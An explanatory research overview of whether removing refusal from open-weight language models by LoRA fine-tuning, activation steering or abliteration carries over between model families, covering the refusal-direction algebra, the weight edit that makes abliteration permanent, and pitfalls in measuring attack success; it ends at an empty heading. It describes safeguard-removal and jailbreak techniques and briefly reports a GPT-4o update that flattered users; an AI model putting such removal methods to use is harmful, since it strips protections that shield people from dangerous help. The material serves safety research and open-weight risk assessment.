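# Whether refusal removal by fine-tuning or activation steering transfers across open model families

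## What does it mean for refusal removal to transfer?

Companies train AI language models to decline some requests, such as a request for help with malware or a weapon. Some of these companies also publish their models as large files of numbers, and anyone who has a model's file can change the numbers until the refusals weaken or stop. Researchers have demonstrated this repeatedly since 2023, usually in one model or a handful at a time. It is less clear whether a demonstration in one model is good evidence about another developer's model, which has a different design and training. Researchers say that removal "transfers" or that it does not, but they use the word to mean at least three different things.

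### Open weights and the origin of refusal

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are called weights, and most current models have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Models from one developer that share a design and a training approach form a family, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Mistral's models or the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Most open-weight releases are not open source in the usual sense, because developers publish the weights but not the training data or code, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An outsider who finds that one model loses its refusals faster than another therefore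 often cannot look up what the two developers did differently.

The developer first pretrains the network on an enormous body of text, teaching it to predict what comes next. The resulting base model has most of the knowledge that the finished model will have, but the developer has not yet trained it to refuse any requests.

Developers train a model to refuse during post-training, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples, including polite refusals of harmful requests. In preference optimisation, each example pairs a better and a worse answer to the same request. For a harmful request, the refusal is the better answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, adjusts the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning,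 the model writes its own answers, and a score rewards or penalises each one. That score often comes from human judgements or from a second model that imitates them.

Developers combine these stages in different orders and proportions, and some also train on the output of another company's model. The whole sequence, from pretraining to the last adjustment, is the training pipeline. Two models with quite different pipelines can have the same refusal rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model declines), but the rate alone doesn't indicate whether their refusals are equally hard to remove.

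### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step processes the token's own vector further. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. It computes new activations for every prompt, while its weights stay fixed after training.

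A layer adds to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. If *x* is the vector before a layer, the vector after it is *x* + *a* + *m*, where *a* is the output of the attention step and *m* is the output of the feed-forward step. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every later layer takes this sum as input, so a small intervention at one point can affect all the layers after it and change the whole answer.

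Each model has its own residual stream, with its own width. Even when two models have the same width, there is no particular reason to expect the 500th number in one stream to represent the same thing as the 500th number in the other, because the models started from different random weights and were trained separately.

### Two ways of removing refusal

Fine-tuning removes refusal by training the model further on new examples until it answers requests it used to decline. Activation steering changes the model's activations without further training, by adding or removing a direction in the residual stream associated with refusal. A permanent version, called abliteration, edits that direction out of the weights.

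The fine-tuning result came first. In 2023, Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B was among the most capable open-weight models, and Meta had given it extensive safety training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid most of that training on a single graphics processor for less than $200. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the originals fixed. The altered model refused five of the 520 harmful instructions in a public benchmark. On a second benchmark, which the researchers wrote, the original model refused 744 of 783 requests (95%) and the altered model refused five (0.6%).

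The second benchmark also had 103 questions about copyright, a subject the fine-tuning examples had not covered. With those questions included, the refusal rate was 1.9%, which implies about a dozen refusals on copyright. The removal therefore mostly extended to this subject too. General ability did not suffer, as scores on two standard tests of knowledge and common sense each rose by a hundredth. Refusals were counted by matching stock phrases, and a person also read all 886 answers to the second benchmark and added the refusals that the matching had missed.

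Lermen and colleagues got similar results with the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat, and a later revision of the paper adds Mixtral, a model from Mistral. The three Llama models share a developer and a safety-training programme, so similar results across them are weak evidence about other developers' models. Mixtral is better evidence because it has a different developer, but it is only one model. Other teams reported related results in the same period. According to *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending open-weight models, they found that a handful of adversarial examples was enough to degrade safety training, and that even harmless fine-tuning data could do it.

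Steering acquired its standard form a year later, when Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction in the residual stream governs refusal.

### Three claims under one word

Suppose a team has removed refusal from a small Llama model and now downloads a Qwen model.

The team might start from scratch on the Qwen model. With fine-tuning, they would train it on the same sort of examples for as long as it takes. With steering, they would compute a new direction from its own activations and search for the place where that direction works best. If refusals then fall, the *method* has transferred. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) applied one steering recipe to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and obtained a working direction in each.

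Or the team might reuse the settings it chose for Llama, such as how much to train, where in the network to intervene, and how strongly. If that works, the *settings* have transferred. There is good reason to doubt that they generally do. The best place to take the direction from was different in each of the three models that Cheng and colleagues studied, though this isn't proof, since a second-best place may still work tolerably. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) tested the question more directly in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*. They computed a fresh direction for each of 24 models but held the rest of the procedure fixed, and the results ranged from a collapse of refusal across all categories of harm to no effect. (They work for a security company that wants less restricted models for its own use, and they scored refusals by matching phrases.) Models therefore differ in responsiveness,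 the amount of refusal they lose for a given amount of fine-tuning or steering.

The third possibility exists only for steering. The team could take the direction it found in the Llama model, which is a list of numbers, and insert it into the Qwen model. If refusals fall, the *vector* has transferred. If the two models' residual streams differ in width, the list won't fit, and the team first needs a learned mapping from one model's activations to the other's.

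Showing that settings transfer between models also shows that the method does, but the reverse does not follow. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference. It adapts the 2024 steering method to three diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right, and finds a new direction for each. Refusals fell from 97% to 0% in LLaDA-8B-Instruct and from 98% to 7% in LLaDA-1.5. The third model, MMaDA-8B-MixCoT, refused only 26% of requests before the intervention and 16% after it. A separate safety classifier showed the same trend, rating 99% of LLaDA-8B-Instruct's answers safe before the intervention and 16% after it. The method therefore worked in a kind of model it was not designed for, at least where there was much refusal to remove.

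However, Shnaidman and colleagues chose the location of the direction separately for each model. The sensitive locations were similar in the two LLaDA models, which are closely related, but MMaDA had no well-defined sensitive region.

The direction that had worked best in LLaDA-8B-Instruct produced "no measurable change" in refusals or safety scores when applied, unaltered, to Meta's Llama 3 8B, an ordinary left-to-right model. However, *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) found that removing a direction computed in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B does reduce that model's refusals. So the method works in both LLaDA and Llama models, but the vector from LLaDA did not transfer to Llama 3.

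This result comes from one vector and one pair of models, with very different architectures and no mapping between them, so it doesn't show that vectors never transfer. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) did use a mapping, each way between three pairs of models, and the transferred direction worked much like the target's own. In the pair that had looked most doubtful, removing a direction mapped from Mamba (a design without attention) to Mistral gave an attack success rate of 60%, against 27% for a random direction. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that draw a response judged harmful. However, fitting a mapping requires activations from the target model, and someone who can collect those can usually compute the target's own direction as well. Success with a mapping is therefore interesting mainly as evidence that two models represent refusal in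 similar ways, and it adds little to what an attacker could already do.

Even the method does not transfer to every model. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* reports that removal worked in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but comparable interventions on the refusal direction had much less effect in Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, although the internal geometry looked just as promising. The Qwen models are larger than the Llama and Mistral models, so either family or size could explain the difference.

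### Why the distinction matters

A developer that discovers a fault in a model it hosts can repair or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting platforms can take a model down, as Bengio and colleagues note, and this will stop many casual users, but copies stay in circulation. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. A developer therefore has to find out before release how easily refusal can be removed.

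Ordinary customisation can also remove a model's safeguards unintentionally. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists this as an accident risk, since common and harmless datasets can erode safeguards. A firm that adapts an open-weight model to its own paperwork would want to know whether a warning about another model applies to its own.

Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. For the others, people extrapolate from models that someone has tested.

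In *Position*, a paper from the company Martian, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose a law requiring every laboratory with a frontier model to release a small "analog" of it for public study. Their case depends on the premise that safety interventions found in small open models "reliably transfer" to large ones. Much of their direct evidence concerns steering vectors, for refusal and other behaviours, moved between models through a mapping. They report that the transferred vectors typically came within 5 to 10% of native ones. This supports the claim that steering vectors transfer through a mapping, but it does not establish that two models lose refusal at the same rate under the same fine-tuning. The proposed analog would also share the large model's training data, objectives and, roughly, its architecture, so even if the argument is right, it does not show that interventions transfer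 between different developers' model families.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already permits a limited inference of this kind. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers only the most advanced models, allows a developer to skip independent external evaluation of a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the new model must not score materially higher on capability benchmarks, raise any materially different risk scenario, or have any known difference in its safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk materially. The developer must also know the reference model in detail and leave a safety margin for uncertainty.

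These conditions are sensible, but capability benchmarks do not measure responsiveness, and differences that nobody has tested for remain unknown. A common origin also gives little reassurance that models are similar. *aiXamine* (2026) evaluated safety, security and privacy across many models. It found that models with the same base architecture but different safety training often differed more in their safety profiles than models from separate developers.

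## How do fine-tuning and steering remove refusal?

A language model generates a refusal, like any other response, one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software running it picks one, and the cycle repeats with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that each model they studied tended to begin refusals with one of a few characteristic phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". They used the probability of those first tokens to quickly estimate how likely the model was to refuse. Fine-tuning and steering both work by lowering that probability.

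### Fine-tuning makes another response more probable

Supervised fine-tuning makes a written response *y* to a request *x* more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the objective as maximising

Σ log P(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁),

where the sum runs over every token of every response. The loss is the same sum with its sign reversed. Nothing in the formula mentions refusal. But the probabilities of all possible responses to a request add up to one, so an answer can only gain what other responses lose. If the model used to refuse the request, most of the loss falls on refusal, because refusal had most of the probability.

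Suppose a model opens its response to a request with a refusal phrase 95% of the time. The odds of refusal are 19 to 1, and their natural logarithm is about 2.9. Training that lowers the log-odds by 2 reduces the probability of refusal to 72%, and training that lowers them by 6 reduces it to between 4% and 5%. Many researchers, including Arditi and colleagues, test models with greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. Under greedy decoding, the model still refuses this request every time at 72%, and never refuses it once the probability falls below 50%. Such a test can therefore show no change even when training has brought a model most of the way to that threshold. Two models that both refuse everything may also start at very different distances from the threshold.

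Fine-tuning also removes refusal for requests outside the training data because the same weights process every request. This would explain why the fine-tuned Llama 2 models also answered questions about copyright.

LoRA builds its addition to a weight matrix *W*₀, with *d* rows and *k* columns, from two thin matrices, *B* (*d* by *r*) and *A* (*r* by *k*):

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*.

The rank of the update, *r*, limits how many independent directions the change can have. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, the original matrix has 16.8 million weights and LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues proposed the method because they hypothesized that adapting a model to a new task needs only a low-rank change. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, they could train as little as 0.01% of that number. Adding *BA* to *W*₀ after training gives an altered model of the same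 size and format as the original.

### Preference training rewards only a gap

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the DPO loss for a preferred response *y*⁺ and a dispreferred response *y*⁻ as

−log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))]).

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the frozen copy, β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to that copy, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Each update pushes the probability of *y*⁺ up and that of *y*⁻ down, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Either response can be the refusal, depending on the training data.

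A supervised loss falls only if the target response becomes more probable. The DPO loss depends on how probable the preferred response (*y*⁺) is relative to the rejected one (*y*⁻), so it can fall while both become less probable. Suppose *y*⁺ drops from 50% to 30% and *y*⁻ from 10% to 1%. The ratio between them rises from 5 to 30, but the total probability of all other responses also rises, from 40% to 69%.

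Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unintentional Unalignment* that preference training can weaken the refusals it is meant to strengthen. When they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They traced the problem to preference pairs whose two responses were too similar in the model's internal representation, and removing the most similar pairs prevented it.

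Since that similarity depends on the model, the same preference pairs can affect two models differently. In a simpler experiment, Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The largest fall in the probability of "No" during training, averaged over ten runs, was from 0.85 to 0.01 in OLMo-1B but only from 0.65 to 0.44 in Gemma-2B. Because the experiment tested one-word answers, it is weak evidence of how large the difference would be for refusals, but it does give a reason to doubt that preference-training settings carry over between families.

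### The algebra of steering

To find a refusal direction for steering, researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the residual-stream vector at a chosen point, and average it over each set. The refusal direction is the harmful average minus the harmless average. Some later work instead groups prompts by whether the model refused them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which studies Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, subtracts the average over answered prompts from the average over refused prompts. The two definitions can give different directions in a model that answers many harmful requests.

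Call the difference *d*, and let *r* be the same vector scaled to length 1. For a residual-stream vector *h*, the dot product *r*·*h* (multiply matching entries and add up the results) measures how far *h* extends along *r*. Three operations matter here:

- adding the direction: *h′* = *h* + *d*
- subtracting it: *h′* = *h* − *d*
- projecting it out: *h′* = *h* − *r*(*r*·*h*)

Projection removes however much of *r* each vector contains, while addition and subtraction move every vector by the same amount. After projection, *r*·*h′* is exactly zero because *r*·*r* = 1.

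In an invented model whose residual stream has only two numbers, harmful requests average (4, 6) and harmless ones average (1, 2), so the difference is *d* = (3, 4). Dividing *d* by its length, 5, gives *r* = (0.6, 0.8). For a harmful request at *h* = (5, 5), *r*·*h* = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and removing the component along *r* leaves (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

| Request | Original | After adding *d* | After subtracting *d* | After projecting out *r* |
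|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (5, 5) | (8, 9) | (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Harmless | (2, 1) | (5, 5) | (−1, −3) | (0.8, −0.6) |

Adding *d* moves the harmless request to where the harmful one was, so later layers receive the input that normally leads to a refusal. Subtracting *d* moves the harmful request to where the harmless one was, but it also moves the harmless one to (−1, −3), far from the model's normal activations. Projection moves the harmless request much less. It also puts both requests at the same point, but only because the example has two dimensions and convenient numbers. In a real residual stream with thousands of dimensions, projection removes one dimension and keeps all other differences between the requests.

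### Why editing the weights does the same thing

This projection has to run every time the model computes an activation. Arditi and colleagues show that a single permanent edit to the weights has the same effect.

A component of a layer takes an input *t*, multiplies it by a weight matrix *W*, and adds the result to the stream, so that *h* becomes *h* + *Wt*. Projecting *r* out of the sum gives

*h* − *r*(*r*·*h*) + *Wt* − *r*(*r*·*Wt*).

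If earlier steps have already removed *r* from *h*, then *r*·*h* is zero and the second term vanishes, leaving *h* + *W′t*, where *W′* = *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*. The matrix *rr*ᵀ extracts the part of a vector that lies along *r*, so an edited component can no longer write anything along *r*. If every component that writes to the stream is edited this way, including the one that supplies the initial vectors, then *r* never enters the stream and there is nothing to project out.

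In the toy model, editing the activation and editing the weights give the same result. If the stream holds (0.8, −0.6) and the next component adds (2, 1), the sum is (2.8, 0.4). Editing the activation removes the part of that sum along *r*, which has length 2, and leaves (1.6, −1.2). Editing the weights changes what the component adds to (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), so the sum is again (1.6, −1.2). The weight-edited model is an ordinary model file that needs no extra software, so abliterated models can circulate like any other.

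### One direction in each of thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in 13 chat models from five families: Qwen (1.8 to 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). They classified the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning and the Gemma and Llama models as aligned by preference optimisation, so the sample covers two kinds of safety training.

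For every model, they computed candidate directions at many places in the network. They kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed, provided that it also induced refusal when added and barely changed the model's behaviour on harmless requests. Then they ran two causal tests on new requests.

To test whether refusal depends on the direction, the researchers projected it out and gave each model 100 harmful instructions. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. With the direction removed, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. In Llama 3 8B, the share of responses containing a refusal phrase dropped from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate safety classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%.

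To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, they added it to the models' activations while the models processed 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse these too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

Disturbing the network in any direction could also reduce refusals. Leung (2026) tested this in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, a small personal reproduction on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Removing the fitted direction lowered refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, while removing a random direction of matched size left it at 100%. Adding the fitted direction raised refusal of harmless requests from 16% to 84%, while adding the random one lowered it to 9%. A second run with resampled instructions gave the same pattern. This is one small model, but the gap is too wide to attribute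 to general disruption. Leung also tried Gemma 3 1B but abandoned it because it refused only about 40% of harmful requests before any intervention.

Arditi and colleagues compared Llama 2 and Qwen on a second benchmark, HarmBench, with 159 harmful requests, and used a classifier to judge whether each attack succeeded. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

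| Model | Unaltered, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2 looks far more resistant than Qwen with default system prompts, but most of the difference disappears without them. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's does not. This doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, because giving Llama 2's prompt to the two smaller Qwen models only lowered their attack success rates to 75.5% and 78.0%. Across 12 varied system prompts, the altered Llama 2 7B had an average attack success rate of 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while the altered Qwen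 7B averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The Llama 2 models apparently still follow written safety instructions after losing the direction. Whether this counts as more robust refusal depends on who controls the system prompt, which anyone who holds the weights can change.

The edit did little damage to general ability. Scores on most standard benchmarks moved by a point or less on average, although Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on a test of school mathematics and Yi 34B also lost points on two tests. However, all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions come close to topics that models refuse.

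"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" acknowledges that its results may not hold for untested models, especially larger or proprietary ones. It also acknowledges that its method for extracting the refusal direction relies on heuristics and is probably not the best available, and that each of its measures of coherence is flawed. The paper describes itself as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of extraction.

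They also don't establish what the direction represents, which might be harm or danger rather than refusal itself. Later work supports this concern. *Minionese*, a 2026 study of multilingual safety, summarises research that separates a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. One direction can be enough to switch off a behaviour even if the model also represents that behaviour in other ways.

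Arditi and colleagues found a separate refusal direction in each of the 13 models. The same search procedure succeeded in five model families, which is strong evidence that the method transfers. The study doesn't test whether the vector transfers, because they never moved a direction from one model into another. It also doesn't show that settings transfer, since the search chose a new location for every model.

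### Do the two methods change the same thing?

Arditi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to compare fine-tuning with projection. After fine-tuning, the model refused no requests and 8% of its responses were rated safe. After projection, it refused 1% of requests and 15% of its responses were rated safe. Subtracting the direction suppressed refusal as effectively as projecting it out, but it made the model markedly worse at predicting its own normal answers to harmless requests, as the toy example would suggest. Fine-tuning requires examples of harmful answers, while projection requires only requests.

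Fine-tuning and steering are closely related algebraically. Replacing *W* with *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W* is a rank-one change, so it has the form of a LoRA update with *B* = −*r* and *A* = *r*ᵀ*W*. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper about image generators, argues the converse, that a rank-one LoRA is a steering vector whose strength varies with the input.

A trained LoRA update sometimes acts much like a constant vector added to the model's activations. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as consistently choosing the risky option, and found that the update added nearly the same direction whatever the text. None of their tasks involved refusal. They also trained steering vectors directly, and vectors from different random starts produced the same behavior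 despite pointing in quite different directions. So even if fine-tuning removes refusal by adding a constant vector, that vector need not resemble the difference of means.

Fine-tuning can also move the refusal direction itself. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the direction in three models during ordinary instruction fine-tuning and found that it drifted in all three, with the largest drift early in training.

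Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how fine-tuning removes refusal. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, they fine-tuned six models from four families on harmful examples until the models almost never refused. Before fine-tuning, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell harmful requests from benign ones. The same probe still ranked harmful requests above benign ones in the fine-tuned models, with scores from 0.75 to 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models therefore still had the information needed to recognise a harmful request after they stopped refusing. Base models with no safety training separated the same requests almost as well, so some of that information has little to do with safety training.

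Lee and colleagues then copied the original model's activations at a single layer into the fine-tuned model as it wrote. When that layer was at or beyond a certain depth, the model refused again. The later layers could evidently still produce a refusal given the right input, even though fine-tuning had altered them too. Projection, by contrast, deletes the component of the activations on which harmful and harmless requests differ on average. Two models with the same refusal rate after removal can therefore be in different internal states, and how readily a family responds to steering is only indirect evidence of how readily it responds to fine-tuning.

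## How is transfer measured, and when does the measure mislead?

To test whether removal transfers, researchers put harmful requests to each altered model and count how many it still refuses. The result depends on what they count as a refusal, how many answers they collect per request, which requests they use and how many times they repeat the alteration. If two studies differ in any of these, their results can differ in ways that look like a difference between model families.

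### Refusing less and helping more

Besides the refusal rate, many studies report harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that get a response rated harmful by a judge, usually another model. The attack success rate is normally harmful compliance measured after an attack, but some studies count every response that isn't a refusal as a success.

A model can stop refusing and still give a harmless, wrong or incoherent answer, so the rates of refusal and harmful compliance don't add up to 100%. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) edited ten models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families with several methods, and put 972 harmful requests to each of the 42 edited models. The WildGuard classifier labelled 32.3% of responses from the 32 larger edited models as refusals. Of the remaining responses, a second classifier rated 75.1% harmful, while WildGuard rated 55.8%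 harmful. The attack success rate is therefore 68% if success means any non-refusal, 51% if it means harm according to the second classifier, and 38% if it means harm according to WildGuard.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use at a family dinner. The Mistral model produced a list of abuse, while the Llama model made a mild remark about the economy. The benchmark's evaluator recorded both as fulfilling the request.

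Compliance and harmfulness rates can even move in opposite directions. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on harmless data and tested them on 1,840 unsafe questions. One evaluator measured compliance and another, Llama Guard, harmfulness. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B on general instructions, its harmfulness fell between the first and fifth pass through the data while its compliance rose overall. A researcher using only one of these measures could therefore conclude that further training made the model safer or less safe, depending on which one they chose. The two measures agreed better in larger models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that small models may write less coherent answers, which are harder to judge.

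Incoherent replies caused a worse problem when Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions. The models learned to reply with a single letter, even to harmful requests. The Llama Guard classifier rated many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. Measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% before fine-tuning to 48.7% in the Qwen 4B version with the best science score. The researchers attribute such increases to a loss of capability that the classifier mislabels as a loss of safety.

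### Counting phrases and asking a judge

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the response for stock phrases such as "I cannot", but this can miss refusals that are worded differently. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on safety examples that kept the explanation for refusing but not the refusal statement. Asked how to blow up a house, one such model replied that this is illegal and dangerous and recommended professional help. A phrase search could easily count this refusal as compliance. It is also common for a phrase search to count compliance as refusal, since a model may answer in full and then add a disclaimer that contains one of the phrases.

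Young compared phrase counts with WildGuard's labels on the same responses. When the count covered only the first 100 tokens of each response, the average difference over the 42 edited models was 0.5 percentage points, because positive and negative differences largely canceled out. Ignoring sign, the two methods differed by an average of 7 points per model, and the difference was statistically significant in 25 models. If phrase counting is 7 points too high for one family and 7 points too low for another, two models that WildGuard would score the same will appear 14 points apart.

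When the count covered the full response, it found 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard did, mainly because of phrases late in long answers. Young measured agreement on these full responses with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

Here *pₒ* is the share of responses on which the raters agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own refusal rate but assigned labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the larger edited models, phrase counting found refusals in 42.0% of responses and WildGuard in 32.3%. Random labels at those rates would agree 0.42 × 0.323 + 0.58 × 0.677 = 53% of the time. The two methods agreed on 72%, so κ = 0.19/0.47 = 0.40. On the unedited models they agreed on 92%, against 70% by chance, so κ was 0.73.

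Counting refusal phrases is therefore much more reliable on unedited models than on edited ones, which are the models removal research needs to measure. Most removal tools also use these counts to choose between possible edits, so they favor edits that make a model avoid the phrases, whether or not it complies.

Automatic judges agree better with each other. WildGuard and a second judge, Qwen3Guard, agreed with a kappa of 0.90 on the original models and 0.82 on the edited ones. Both could still be making the same mistakes, since nobody checked their labels for the edited models by hand. In earlier work that Young cites, WildGuard's kappa with human labels was 0.61, compared with 0.37 for phrase matching and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges.

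A judge may also share a developer or training data with one of the model families being compared. The Allen Institute for AI developed both WildGuard and OLMo, and OLMo's training data include about 50,000 prompts from the dataset used to train WildGuard, but the second judge gave similar results for OLMo.

An attack can also change the kind of answer a judge has to assess. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that reword a request without changing the model's weights. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded in 96.0% of cases when scored by phrase matching, but in only 2.7% when scored by a judge that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. Of the 50 responses they reviewed from one model, 31 simply translated the request back into English.

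### One attempt or a hundred

The usual formula for the attack success rate counts a request as a success if any of up to *K* responses succeeds. If each response independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90, although the model is equally likely to refuse each time. Nguyen and colleagues showed the effect on Llama 2 7B, using ordinary requests and no attack. In their main test, the success rate was zero by every scoring method. With 100 sampled responses per request, it rose to 100% by phrase matching and 50% by the judge. Some of these responses were incoherent or off topic, and choosing among many responses gives a judge more chances to make a mistake.

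Other researchers repeat the test to make it stricter. *The Great Pretender* (2026) discards successes that happened by chance, and warns that the attack success rate can drop sharply as the number of repeats rises from one to ten. If a model answers half the time, it will answer all ten times in only about one in a thousand trials. A study that requires ten answers out of ten would therefore report a rate near zero, while a study that requires only one would report a rate near 100%.

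Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing attacks by different measures to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Adding patients would not fix the trial, because the two survival rates measure different things. The paper discusses prompt attacks and sets aside attacks on the weights, but the argument applies equally to both.

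### Where the model started

Models also differ in how much they refuse before anyone alters them. One of the methods that Young used removes a direction computed from the difference of means, as described in the previous section. Its effects on two models of similar age show why the choice of scale matters:

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Mistral-Small-2409 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal before | 76.8% | 55.7% |
| Refusal after | 47.4% | 32.8% |
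| Fall in percentage points | 29.4 | 22.9 |
| Fall as a share of initial refusal | 38% | 41% |
| Fall in log-odds | 1.30 | 0.95 |

Qwen's refusal rate fell more in percentage points and in log-odds, but Mistral lost a larger share of its original refusal rate. An attacker can use the fall in points to see how many more requests the model will answer, while a developer can use the share to see how much of the safeguard is gone. Young reports results on several scales. In three of 21 comparisons that adjust for the starting refusal rate, the model that lost more in points was not the one that lost more in log-odds.

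Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, uses a normalised measure:

Δ = (*c*_post − *c*_base) / (1 − *c*_base),

where *c*_base and *c*_post are the compliance rates before and after removal. Since compliance is one minus refusal, Δ is simply the share of initial refusal that the model lost, or 0.38 for the Qwen model and 0.41 for the Mistral model.

Ivanova needed this measure because Qwen2.5-14B already complied with most harmful requests in some languages, including 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, though only 24.7% in Belarusian. Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in Belarusian to 99%, a Δ of nearly 1. When Ivanova instead removed a direction computed from Tajik prompts, Δ in Tajik was zero because compliance stayed at 92%. Without the starting rate for comparison, that 92% would look like a successful removal.

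Normalised scores can mislead when a model refuses few requests to begin with. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir by about 16 points, but Δ was −1.30 because the formula divides by the 12% of requests that the model had refused. If a model refuses eight requests in a hundred, each of those eight changes Δ by 0.125. A model that hardly refuses is a poor test of refusal removal even without normalising, so the diffusion model that refused only 26% of requests before steering provides little evidence about whether the method transfers. Dropping such models is sensible, but a study that does so should name them, or readers will think it tested fewer families than it did.

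### How much changes when nothing changes

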